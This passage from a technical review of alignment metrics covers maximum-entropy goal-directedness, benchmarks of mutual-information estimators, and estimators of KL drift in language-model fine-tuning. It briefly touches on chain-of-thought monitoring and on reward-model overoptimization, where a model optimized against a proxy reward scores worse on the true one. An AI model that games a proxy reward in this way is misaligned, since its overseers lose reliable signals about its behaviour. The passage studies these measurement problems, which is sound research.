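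| 2.30 | 0.99 | −0.236 |

The prediction matches the mouse's behaviour at the best β, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The MEG is then 0.193 nats. If the mouse always went towards the cheese, the MEG would be ln 2 nats, the maximum for one decision between two actions. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the MEG unchanged.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.193, with β = −0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign. The score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one even if the agent is equally reliable in both.

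MEG differs from mutual information when situations are not equally likely. Suppose the cheese is on the left 90% of the time and a mouse always goes left. Its movements have no mutual information with the cheese's location, but it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, so its MEG is 0.368 nats. If the cheese were on each side equally often, the same behaviour would have a MEG of zero.

### Computing the score

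When a task has several steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent does later. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm handles this as follows:

1. Choose a starting value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the value of each action, assuming that later actions also follow the maximum-entropy rule with this β. These values give the policy π_β.
3. Compare the average utility of the real system with that of π_β. Raise β if the system does better, and lower it if it does worse.
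4. Repeat until the two averages match, then compute the score.

The predictive score is a concave function of β, so this search cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally best.

The evaluator has to specify the utility function and the variables it depends on, and needs either the system's policy or a sample of its behaviour. The evaluator must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings alone are not enough. Overfitting is a minor problem because only β is fitted to the behaviour. Computing π_β in a large environment is a bigger problem, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it may be intractable.

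They tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They scored each policy against both the true reward and a reward that a neural network searched for.

| Policy | MEG, true reward | MEG, searched reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of three squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
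| Optimal, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |

The scores fell as the agent acted more randomly, as they should. The score for the true reward also generally fell as the goal grew larger, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

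The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 nats is surprisingly large for an agent that acted at random only one time in ten. A likely reason is that the maximum-entropy policies rarely make serious mistakes, whereas this agent's random steps were as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction. The score therefore depends on how much probability the predictors assign to the kind of errors the agent makes.

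These experiments were small, and the algorithm took the policies themselves as input. They do not show how accurate the score would be for an agent that the evaluator knows only from a few recorded runs.

### When the utility is unknown

When an evaluator suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which one, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, adjusting the utility and β together. In CliffWorld, this search found a narrower goal than the official one. When the official goal covered four squares, the optimal policy headed for the nearest ones, so a reward for only those nearest squares predicted its behaviour better.

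With a neural network, the search may stop at a suboptimal utility, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. This seems to have happened in CliffWorld with the one-square goal, where the reward it found scored 34.3 nats on average and the true reward scored 37.8. A network of that size could almost certainly represent the true reward on a grid of 40 squares, so the search probably missed it.

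Sampling behaviour can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two options in each of 20 situations, and the evaluator sees each choice once. If the class contains a utility function for every combination of preferences, one of them will fit all 20 choices. The estimated score is then 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, although the true score is zero. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the utility function using some recordings and computing the score on others.

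Even with unlimited data, a class can be too flexible. If utilities may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But the score may be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out the variable that the system optimizes.

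One of their theorems makes choosing variables somewhat easier. If a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through certain earlier variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An evaluator can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal in its near-term effects, but cannot tell from the score which of the two is the system's ultimate goal.

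### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures like MEG show how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property of the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals may predict the same movements in an ordinary test. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which a model of a single agent in a passive environment cannot represent.

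Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that one cannot recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. For example, a mouse that runs away from the cheese may dislike it, or may want it and be wrong about where it is.

The best reply is to accept that the result depends on the observer's choices and to state those choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency requires a reference frame, including a boundary around the system and a rule for what counts as a meaningful goal. They suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same reply for formal measures of goal-directedness, since these measures specify which candidate objectives the score refers to. *A Quantifiable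 Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the frame, it is no longer an objective feature of a system.

The reply supports a limited claim. Once two evaluators agree on the environment, the variables and the class of utilities, MEG has a single true value, and they can check each other's estimates. They can also test on new data whether "wants any cheese" predicts better than "wants this piece of cheese". But no single number measures the system's goal-directedness in general, and a low score does not show that the system has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

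The choice of candidate goals matters even for simple language model agents. Arghal and colleagues placed a key that had no use in some of their grids. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An evaluator who considered only the official goal would have treated those moves as random errors.

MEG also mixes goal-directedness with ability, because an agent that tries hard and fails can behave much like one that does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They test its skills separately, simulate how well it would do if it used them fully, and compute

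(actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

A model scores 0.8 if it builds a 16.6 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm on average and full use of its skills would give 17 cm. Most of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on some tasks. Many estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. This measure uses average results instead of entropies, so it avoids the estimation problems of information measures, but the evaluator still has to decide which skills are relevant.

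Neither measure guarantees anything about a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in an unfamiliar setting from its past behaviour, even if a world model guides the agent. For example, until someone moves the cheese, the mouse that always goes left looks like one that wants cheese and usually finds it.

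## Tests of estimators on data with known answers

The theorems in the earlier sections mostly describe worst-case data. To measure errors on more ordinary data, researchers run estimators on samples whose true mutual information they know. On artificial data with less than 2 nats of mutual information, the best estimators are off by less than 0.1 nats on average with 10,000 samples. The errors grow when the mutual information is higher, samples are scarce, or the data are raw images, and no estimator is best in every case.

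### How to build a test

The simplest test uses two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, because their mutual information has an exact formula:

I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.75 have 0.413 nats of mutual information. Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.795 have 0.5 nats each and 10 nats in total. Song and Ermon compared InfoNCE, NWJ and SMILE on this Gaussian task.

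Researchers can make a test harder by applying an invertible transformation to X or Y, such as cubing every value. By the data processing inequality, neither the transformation nor its inverse can add information, so the true mutual information stays the same. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) uses transformations that spread the values evenly between 0 and 1, lengthen the tails, or twist the points into a spiral.

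Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Mixtures and the Neural Critics* that invertible transformations preserve the whole distribution of the log-ratio ln[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], not just its average, which is the mutual information. For the mouse, the log-ratio is 0.47 in 80% of cases and −0.92 in the rest. For a pair of Gaussians, it is distributed symmetrically around its average with variance ρ², and invertible transformations of the data don't change this. To get other distributions, Czyż and colleagues mix several Gaussians. There is no simple formula for the mixture's mutual information, but the densities are known, so averaging the exact log-ratio over a large sample gives the true value as precisely as needed.

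Real images can also have a known mutual information. The researcher picks a digit at random and then draws two different handwritten images of it. The images share only the digit's identity, so with ten equally common digits their mutual information is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, provided the digit is always recognisable. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) lower this value by passing the label through a binary symmetric channel, which flips a two-valued label with a fixed probability. With two equally common classes and a 20% chance of a flip, the true value is 0.193 nats. Foresti and colleagues extend the idea to continuous quantities by pairing images whose brightness levels are correlated.

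### Nearest neighbours and the 2023 suite

The best-known estimator without a neural network is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, based on distances between samples. It works as follows:

1. For each sample, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, comparing X and Y together.
2. Count how many samples are within that distance in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y).
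3. If X and Y were independent, about n_x n_y/N of the N samples would be that close in both. Compare this number with k and average the logarithm of the ratio over all samples.

Suppose there are 10,000 samples, k is 5, and 100 samples are close in X and 100 in Y. Under independence, one sample would be close in both. There are five, which suggests about ln 5 = 1.6 nats. The actual formula replaces each logarithm with a similar function, the digamma function ψ, to correct for small counts:

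Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

This gives 1.5 nats in the example.

*Beyond Normal* tests nine estimators on forty tasks with true mutual information of up to 2 nats, using ten samples of 10,000 points for each task. Most tasks with one-dimensional variables or plain Gaussians were easy. KSG did badly when only a few dimensions mattered. In the "2-pair" tasks, two components of X each have a correlation of 0.8 with a component of Y, the other components are noise, and the true value is 1.02 nats. KSG's estimate was about 70% of the true value with five components in each variable, and about 10% with 25. The irrelevant components dominate the distances between points, so a point's nearest neighbours are no longer similar in the components that matter. Neural estimators can learn to ignore the noise, and their accuracy was stable on these tasks.

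Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) assumes the data are Gaussian and applies the corresponding formula. It needed few samples and often worked even on transformed data, but it failed on the spiral and on Student distributions, which have long tails. In some of the Student tasks, X and Y are uncorrelated, but an extreme value of one makes an extreme value of the other more likely. Every estimator had trouble with these tasks. Shortening the tails helped, but accuracy remained far below that for Gaussian data of similar size and information content.

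The mixture tests were harder still, although none had more than three dimensions in total or 1.5 nats of information. With 5,000 samples, KSG was consistently the best of five estimators, CCA detected no information, and all five failed on a task in which Y varies in waves across a two-dimensional X. In a separate test, replacing 5% of Gaussian measurements with unrelated noise made CCA unreliable, while KSG, MINE and InfoNCE still worked. An evaluator who relies on a Gaussian formula therefore needs to know that the data, including any failed measurements, are nearly Gaussian.

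### Diffusion estimators and the July 2026 benchmark

Diffusion models are best known for generating images, which they do by learning to remove noise. The estimator MINDE uses the same skill to measure information. It adds noise to X in small steps and trains a network to remove it, sometimes with access to Y and sometimes without. If Y is informative about X, seeing it changes the network's predictions. The mutual information is a sum of squared changes over all noise levels, up to a remainder that vanishes with enough noise:

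I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E‖s(xₜ|y) − s(xₜ)‖² dt

Here xₜ is X after noise has been added for time t, and s is the score, the direction in which log-probability rises fastest at xₜ.

Squares cannot be negative, so random errors in the two predictions tend to push the estimate up. Another bias arises at the start of the process, because the network never trains on completely clean data and so misses information that even a little noise destroys. Two Gaussians with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ have a mutual information of 10.0 nats, but adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to each lowers it to 3.1 nats.

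In a July 2026 benchmark, Foresti and colleagues compared such diffusion estimators with nearest-neighbour methods and variational bounds. One set of tests used artificial variables with one to three dimensions, and eleven true values from 0 to 10 nats. Nearest-neighbour methods beat the variational bounds on these tests, especially at high values, and needed far less computing. But they were still inaccurate. Even at its best setting, k = 1, KSG had an average error of 1.8 nats on the Gaussian tests.

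Part of the difficulty at high values is numerical. A correlation of 0.999999, which corresponds to 6.56 nats of mutual information, is barely distinguishable from 1 in standard single precision. Estimates in the benchmark levelled off near 6.56 nats, even for Gaussian data.

Diffusion estimators did better when the information was spread over many dimensions. With 64 dimensions in each variable, 100,000 training samples and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE estimated about 100 nats on Gaussian data. When the researchers transformed each component to a uniform distribution, it estimated only 50, although the dependence between X and Y was the same. With small samples, diffusion estimators were the least efficient and tended to overestimate.

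The estimators ranked differently in the tests on images. The table gives average errors in nats for pairs of handwritten digits and for photographs that a neural network had first compressed to 16 numbers each.

| Estimator | Digits paired by label, truth 2.3 | Digits paired by brightness, truth 5 | Compressed photographs paired by label, truth 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Did not finish | Did not finish | 0.00 |
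| InfoNCE | Did not finish | Did not finish | 0.01 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

The neural estimators failed completely on the uncompressed photographs, but nearly every method in the table was accurate on the compressed ones. The exceptions included WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, which returned zero whatever the true value was, and a version of MINDE that models X and Y jointly, which was wrong by 4 to 6.5 nats.

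Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and they recommend compressing data before estimating. Compression works well in this test because the two photographs share only their class, which a good image network preserves. An evaluator who does not know what X and Y share cannot be sure that compression preserves it.

### An estimator that needs no new training

Neural estimators normally must be retrained for each new data set. In *ALICE*, Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi (2026) trained a network once, on nearly a million artificial distributions. Given a sample from a new distribution, the network predicts how to remove noise from the sample, and a formula like MINDE's turns these predictions into an estimate. They compared it with other estimators on the forty tasks from *Beyond Normal*. The table shows the average error in nats by sample size.

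| Estimator | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, larger version | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| MINDE | 0.353 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| InfoNCE | 0.887 | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| MINE | 0.248 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| NWJ | Over 10 | 1.261 | 0.130 |
| CCA | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| KSG | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.219 |

ALICE's advantage was large at 1,000 samples and almost gone at 10,000. With 10,000 samples, 35 of its 40 estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true value. The largest errors were on spirals, where its estimates were up to 0.44 nats too low. Its estimates were too high on Gaussian data in which all components are correlated, by 0.23 nats when X and Y had 50 components each.

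On the seven tasks with 25 or 50 components per variable, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 points reduced the larger version's error from 0.153 to 0.086 nats but raised the smaller version's error from 0.197 to 0.241 nats. Both versions had been trained on samples of at most 2,048 points.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well ALICE performs. Its training distributions include Gaussians, Student distributions, data with a few correlated pairs among many irrelevant components, and rotations whose angle grows with distance from the centre, much like the spiral. The forty tasks contain the same kinds of data, so they are a weak test of how ALICE would perform on unfamiliar data. None of the tasks has a true value above 2 nats.

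### Discrete data

La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared 18 entropy estimators on categorical data in *To BEE or Not to BEE*. They generated 1,000 random probability tables per setting, with 256 to 262,144 cells per table, and drew samples of 8 to 16,384 observations from each. They included tables with low, medium and high information to cover the range of possible answers. They computed mutual information from three estimated entropies.

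The next table shows typical errors, in nats, in estimates of mutual information for a joint distribution over 256 cells. Each error is the square root of the published mean squared error. The Chao-Wang-Jost estimator is related to Chao-Shen but also uses the number of values seen exactly twice.

| Estimator | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
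| Miller-Madow | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chao-Wang-Jost | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With 64 samples, one for every four cells, the two Chao estimators had about a third of the plug-in estimator's error. With eight samples, their errors were larger than the plug-in's, about 1.4 nats against 1.0, because so few samples contain hardly any repeats. With 1,024 samples, all four estimators are accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.1 nats would still be much larger than the small values that matter for chain-of-thought monitoring.

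La Torre and colleagues also report the sample size from which each estimator is "stable", meaning that its mean squared error changes by less than 0.1 as the sample grows further. A stable estimator can still be inaccurate. In the example, the plug-in estimate of mutual information is stable from 256 samples, where its typical error is 0.35 nats. Their results for conditional mutual information need checking, because the printed formula gives two of the four entropies the wrong sign. If their code contains the same mistake, those results do not describe conditional mutual information.

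### Checks that need no known answer

Nobody knows the true mutual information between most real variables, but correct values must obey certain rules. Song and Ermon tested whether estimators obey three of these rules on handwritten digits and small photographs. X was an image, and Y was the same image with all but its top rows hidden.

- Independence: when Y shows no rows at all, the estimate should be zero.
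- Data processing: adding a second copy of X, and a second copy of Y with three fewer rows, should leave the estimate unchanged.
- Additivity: for two independent images and the top rows of both, the estimate should double.

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed |
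| Separate generative models | Failed | Failed on photographs | Passed |

The generative method fits one model to X, one to Y and one to the pair, then combines their log-probabilities. Errors in the three models may not cancel, and they matter most when the true value is small. The critic-based estimators did poorly when the true value was large. When Y included many rows of each image, their estimate for two images was about the same as for one, although it should have doubled. For InfoNCE, the log K cap is one likely reason, since an estimate already close to the cap cannot double.

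An estimator that always returned half the true value would pass all three tests, so passing them does not establish accuracy. A failure is more informative because it shows that at least one estimate is wrong, and the tests are easy to run on any data. One example comes from Franzese and colleagues, who used ALICE to estimate how much a living cell's response over two hours reveals about the dose of a signalling protein, for the mix of doses that maximizes this information. The estimate was 1.34 bits from the first nine images of the cell and about 1.05 bits from all forty. Since extra images cannot remove information, at least one of these estimates must be off by at least 0.14 bits.

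An evaluator could apply the same checks to a language model's reasoning and answers. For instance, joining the records of two unrelated prompts should double the estimate.

### The dispute over compression

A well-known dispute in deep learning began with conclusions drawn from an unreliable estimate. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby estimated the mutual information between the inputs of small neural networks and the activations of their inner layers by sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins and counting the results. The estimates rose early in training and then fell slowly. They argued that this second phase, in which the network "compresses" its input by discarding irrelevant details, explains why trained networks work well on new data.

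Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the fall depended on the type of neuron. The original networks used mainly tanh neurons, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. When Saxe's team used the more common ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit, the fall generally disappeared. Networks without the fall could work just as well on new data.

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues explained in 2019 what the bins were measuring. The networks were deterministic, so if every input produces a different pattern of activations, however slight the differences, the activations identify the input completely. The original experiments had 4,096 possible inputs, so the true mutual information between input and activations would then be ln 4096 ≈ 8.3 nats throughout training.

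A single tanh neuron can produce the effect. Suppose its input takes 1,000 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, and its output is tanh(wx) for a weight w. The output is different for every input, so the true information is always ln 1000 = 6.9 nats. With w = 1, the outputs spread over 24 of the 30 bins and the binned estimate is about 3.2 nats. If training raises w to 10, most outputs fall into the two end bins, and the estimate drops to about 1.6 nats even though no information has been lost.

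Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside the networks, which makes the true value finite and able to change. Some of these networks did compress, because activations for inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters and the noise blurred the differences within each cluster. The binned estimates had been tracking this clustering. Clustering is a real property of a network, but it is different from a loss of information, and its apparent size depends on the bin width. The same caution applies to the codes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used for language model activations.

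### A tighter bound need not mean a better representation

Many methods train a network to represent images by maximising a lower bound on mutual information, in the hope that a representation with more information will be more useful. Michael Tschannen and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 on the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits. In one experiment they used networks that are invertible by design, so the true mutual information between the two representations could not change during training. The estimated bound still rose, and a simple classifier became better at identifying the digit from the representation. They also trained an invertible network to make the classifier worse than it was on the raw pixels, again without changing the information.

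In another experiment, more powerful critics gave tighter bounds but worse representations than simple ones. Song and Ermon likewise conclude that the practical success of these methods may have little to do with maximising mutual information. For alignment metrics, an estimator's popularity in machine learning is therefore poor evidence that its estimates are accurate, and a successful result from training on an estimate does not show that the estimate was accurate.

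### Why large estimates do not contradict the theorems

With 100,000 samples, no method can guarantee a lower bound above about 28 nats that holds for every possible distribution. MINDE estimated 100 nats from the same number of samples when the true value was 128, which is consistent with this limit because its estimates carry no guarantee. If the samples came from a fixed list of 10¹⁰ Gaussian pairs, the kind of distribution used to prove the limit, MINDE would again estimate about 100 nats, although the true value would be at most 23.

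MINDE gets close to the truth on real Gaussians because their probability density changes smoothly, so a network that has learned the pattern from the sample can correctly fill in the gaps between points. Foresti and colleagues show that, if the scores are smooth enough, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the dimension and more slowly than the mutual information. The uniform variables break this assumption because their density has sharp edges, and the estimate fell to 50 nats.

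The accuracy of CCA depends even more on the distribution of the data. If two variables are Gaussian and share 5 nats, an evaluator can estimate their correlation from 10,000 samples and use it to calculate the information to within about 0.01 nats. The same formula detected no information in the mixture tests. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that provably no estimator is good for every distribution when data are finite. A test with known answers therefore supports an estimator only for data that resemble the test data.

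### How far the results carry over to text

Far fewer tests use text than numbers or images. Lee and Rhee's benchmark includes text, which it pairs by class, as it does images. Ryu and colleagues tested InfoNCE-anchor on data of this kind, using encoded film reviews. Two film reviews might share only whether the critic liked the film, which is at most one bit, so a test with 10 bits has to combine several reviews. Foresti and colleagues point out that pairing by class makes the task no harder than classification. A language model's reasoning and its answer can share much more than a class, such as a number carried over from an earlier step or a particular choice of words.

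ALICE's results on DNA come a little closer to text, since DNA is a sequence of letters. Franzese and colleagues used 2,994 sequences, half of which contained a promoter, a stretch of DNA that helps switch on a gene. For each window of six letters, they estimated how much information the letters give about whether the sequence contains a promoter. The estimates were near zero for most positions and peaked 30 to 32 letters before the start of the gene, inside a region already known to contain a common promoter pattern. This confirms that the estimator can find where the information is, but not that the height of the peak is right. A window of six DNA letters also has only 4,096 possible values, far fewer than even a short sentence has.

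As the image results suggest, an evaluator could use a language model to compress each text into a few numbers and then apply KSG or InfoNCE. But compressing a chain of thought might remove the unusual wording that a monitor needs to notice.

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities could build a more realistic test from a language model. If the upper and lower bounds computed from many chains of thought and answers for one prompt are close together, they can serve as the known answer. The evaluator could then give the same texts, without their probabilities, to an estimator that uses only samples and measure its error. This would work only up to a few nats, because the bounds are too far apart above that.

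## Measuring how far training has moved a language model

Drift from a reference model is the easiest of the six metrics to estimate, because an evaluator who can read both models' log-probabilities only has to compute an average. It is harder to use the estimate correctly in training and to know which changes it can miss.

### A penalty and a measurement

Reinforcement learning has a language model write answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, which is only a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

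objective = E[reward] − λ KL(p‖q)

Here p is the trained model, q is the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, the divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over texts y sampled from the trained model.

The same quantity, KL divergence, measures how far training has moved a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, its score from the large one first rose and then fell. With d = √KL and fitted constants α and β, this score followed d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, it followed d(α − βd). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL to reach the same score,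 so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

Drift can also predict forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured KL(q‖p), which is averaged over the reference model's outputs, on the new task alone. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that drifted more forgot less. That study estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so sampling error may explain part of the difference between the two results.

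Some developers have stopped using the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists recent agent-training recipes that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Developers can still record the drift in such runs, and Lambert notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Three estimators

Unlike mutual information, drift does not require an output's probability averaged over every possible context, and the ceiling that applies when one distribution is only sampled is not an obstacle here. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators. All of them use texts from the trained model and the ratio r = q(y)/p(y):

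k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½(ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose the trained model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, r = 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Second answer, r = 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Mean | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |
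| Standard deviation | 1.099 | 0.561 | 0.299 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio. It is unbiased, but single values can be negative although the true divergence cannot. k2 is never negative, but here its mean is 44% too high.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the trained model's texts is Σ p × q/p = Σ q = 1, so the added term averages zero and leaves the mean unchanged. Because ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative. The added term is positive when k1 is low and negative when k1 is high, which reduces the scatter. In this example, k1 needs about 14 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision.

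The difference is larger when the two models are almost the same. Schulman tested the estimators on two Gaussian distributions with a divergence of 0.005 nats. k1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value, and k3's was 1.42 times. An evaluator would need 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value. k2's bias was 0.2%, because its mean nearly equals the KL divergence when the distributions are close together. At a true divergence of 0.5 nats, k2's bias was 25% and k3 was only slightly less variable than k1.

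The texts have to come from the trained model. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* says that k3 estimates neither direction of the KL divergence if the text comes from any other source. An evaluator who scores a fixed collection of human-written answers would still get a positive number, but it would not measure how far training has moved the model.

### When k3 breaks down

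k3 becomes unreliable when the trained model has almost stopped writing something that the reference model writes often. Suppose training reduces the probability of a negative film review from 0.5 to one in a million, and treat each kind of review as a single outcome. The true divergence is 0.693 nats. Nearly every sample is a positive review, for which k1 is 0.693 and k3 is 0.193. About once in a million samples, a negative review appears with r = 500,000, and k3 is then about 500,000 too. These rare values supply the missing 0.5 nats of k3's mean and give it a standard deviation of about 500, compared with 0.014 for k1. An evaluator with a thousand samples would almost certainly get 0.193 every time and see no sign of the problem.

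Long texts cause the same difficulty if the evaluator applies k3 to a whole text. For a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 10 nats. If the tokens' log-ratios are independent and roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation of the estimate from a single text is about 4.5 nats with k1 and about 22,000 nats with k3. Applying k3 to each token separately and adding the results reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45 nats. Training programs commonly do this, although a single token can still have a very large ratio.

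### Exact divergences along sampled texts

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The three estimators use only the probability of the token that the model happened to choose. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them:

1. Sample a text from the trained model.
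2. At each position, compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token, given the text so far.
3. Add up these divergences over the text, and average the totals over all sampled texts.

This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average given what the evaluator already knows. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. For a text made of two independent choices like the one in the table above, k1 gives −1.176, 1.022 or 3.219 nats, depending on the answers. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator always gives the true value, 0.511 + 0.511 = 1.022 nats. In real text the estimate still varies, because early tokens affect the divergences at later positions.

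Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They used the openings of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The table gives the mean estimate over all prompts and its standard deviation, in nats.

| Estimator | One text per prompt | Ten texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
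| k3, applied to whole texts | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Even k1 came within about 2% of the mean with 512 total texts, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 nats for a single text. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator had about half of k1's variance, so it needed about half as many texts for the same precision. k3 did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model rarely generated the negative reviews that the reference model tended to generate. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability. The mean would also be low if the samples missed a few rare texts with very large ratios.

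The exact calculation takes little extra time, since the models compute these probabilities anyway, but it can take a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and a training program would have to store a number for each one at every position. They compute the divergence exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one sampled token, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In their training runs with k = 32, leaving out the sampled part made almost no difference to final performance.

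### A correct value can give a wrong gradient

A penalty affects training through its gradient, which describes how the penalty changes with the model's parameters. An unbiased estimate of the divergence can have a biased gradient. Changing the parameters alters both the log-ratio of each text and how often the model writes it, but differentiating the estimate on texts already sampled accounts only for the first effect.

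In the two-answer example, let θ be the trained model's probability of the first answer, currently 0.5. The true divergence changes at a rate of ln(0.5/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.1) = −2.197 per unit of θ, so the penalty should push θ up towards the reference model's 0.9. But differentiating k1 gives +2 for the first answer and −2 for the second, which average to zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to training and, on average, does not move the model towards the reference.

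A program can instead put the estimate in the reward, treating it as a fixed number and subtracting it from the text's score. Training then makes texts with a large penalty less likely. This accounts for only the second effect, but for k1 the result is still correct because the first effect averages to zero.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the placements of k1 and k3 by training two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics problems. The table shows the results alongside the average gradients in the two-answer example, where the correct value is −2.197.

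| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −2.197 | Stable |
| k1 differentiated directly | 0 | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | −0.597 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 differentiated directly | −1.600 | Stable |

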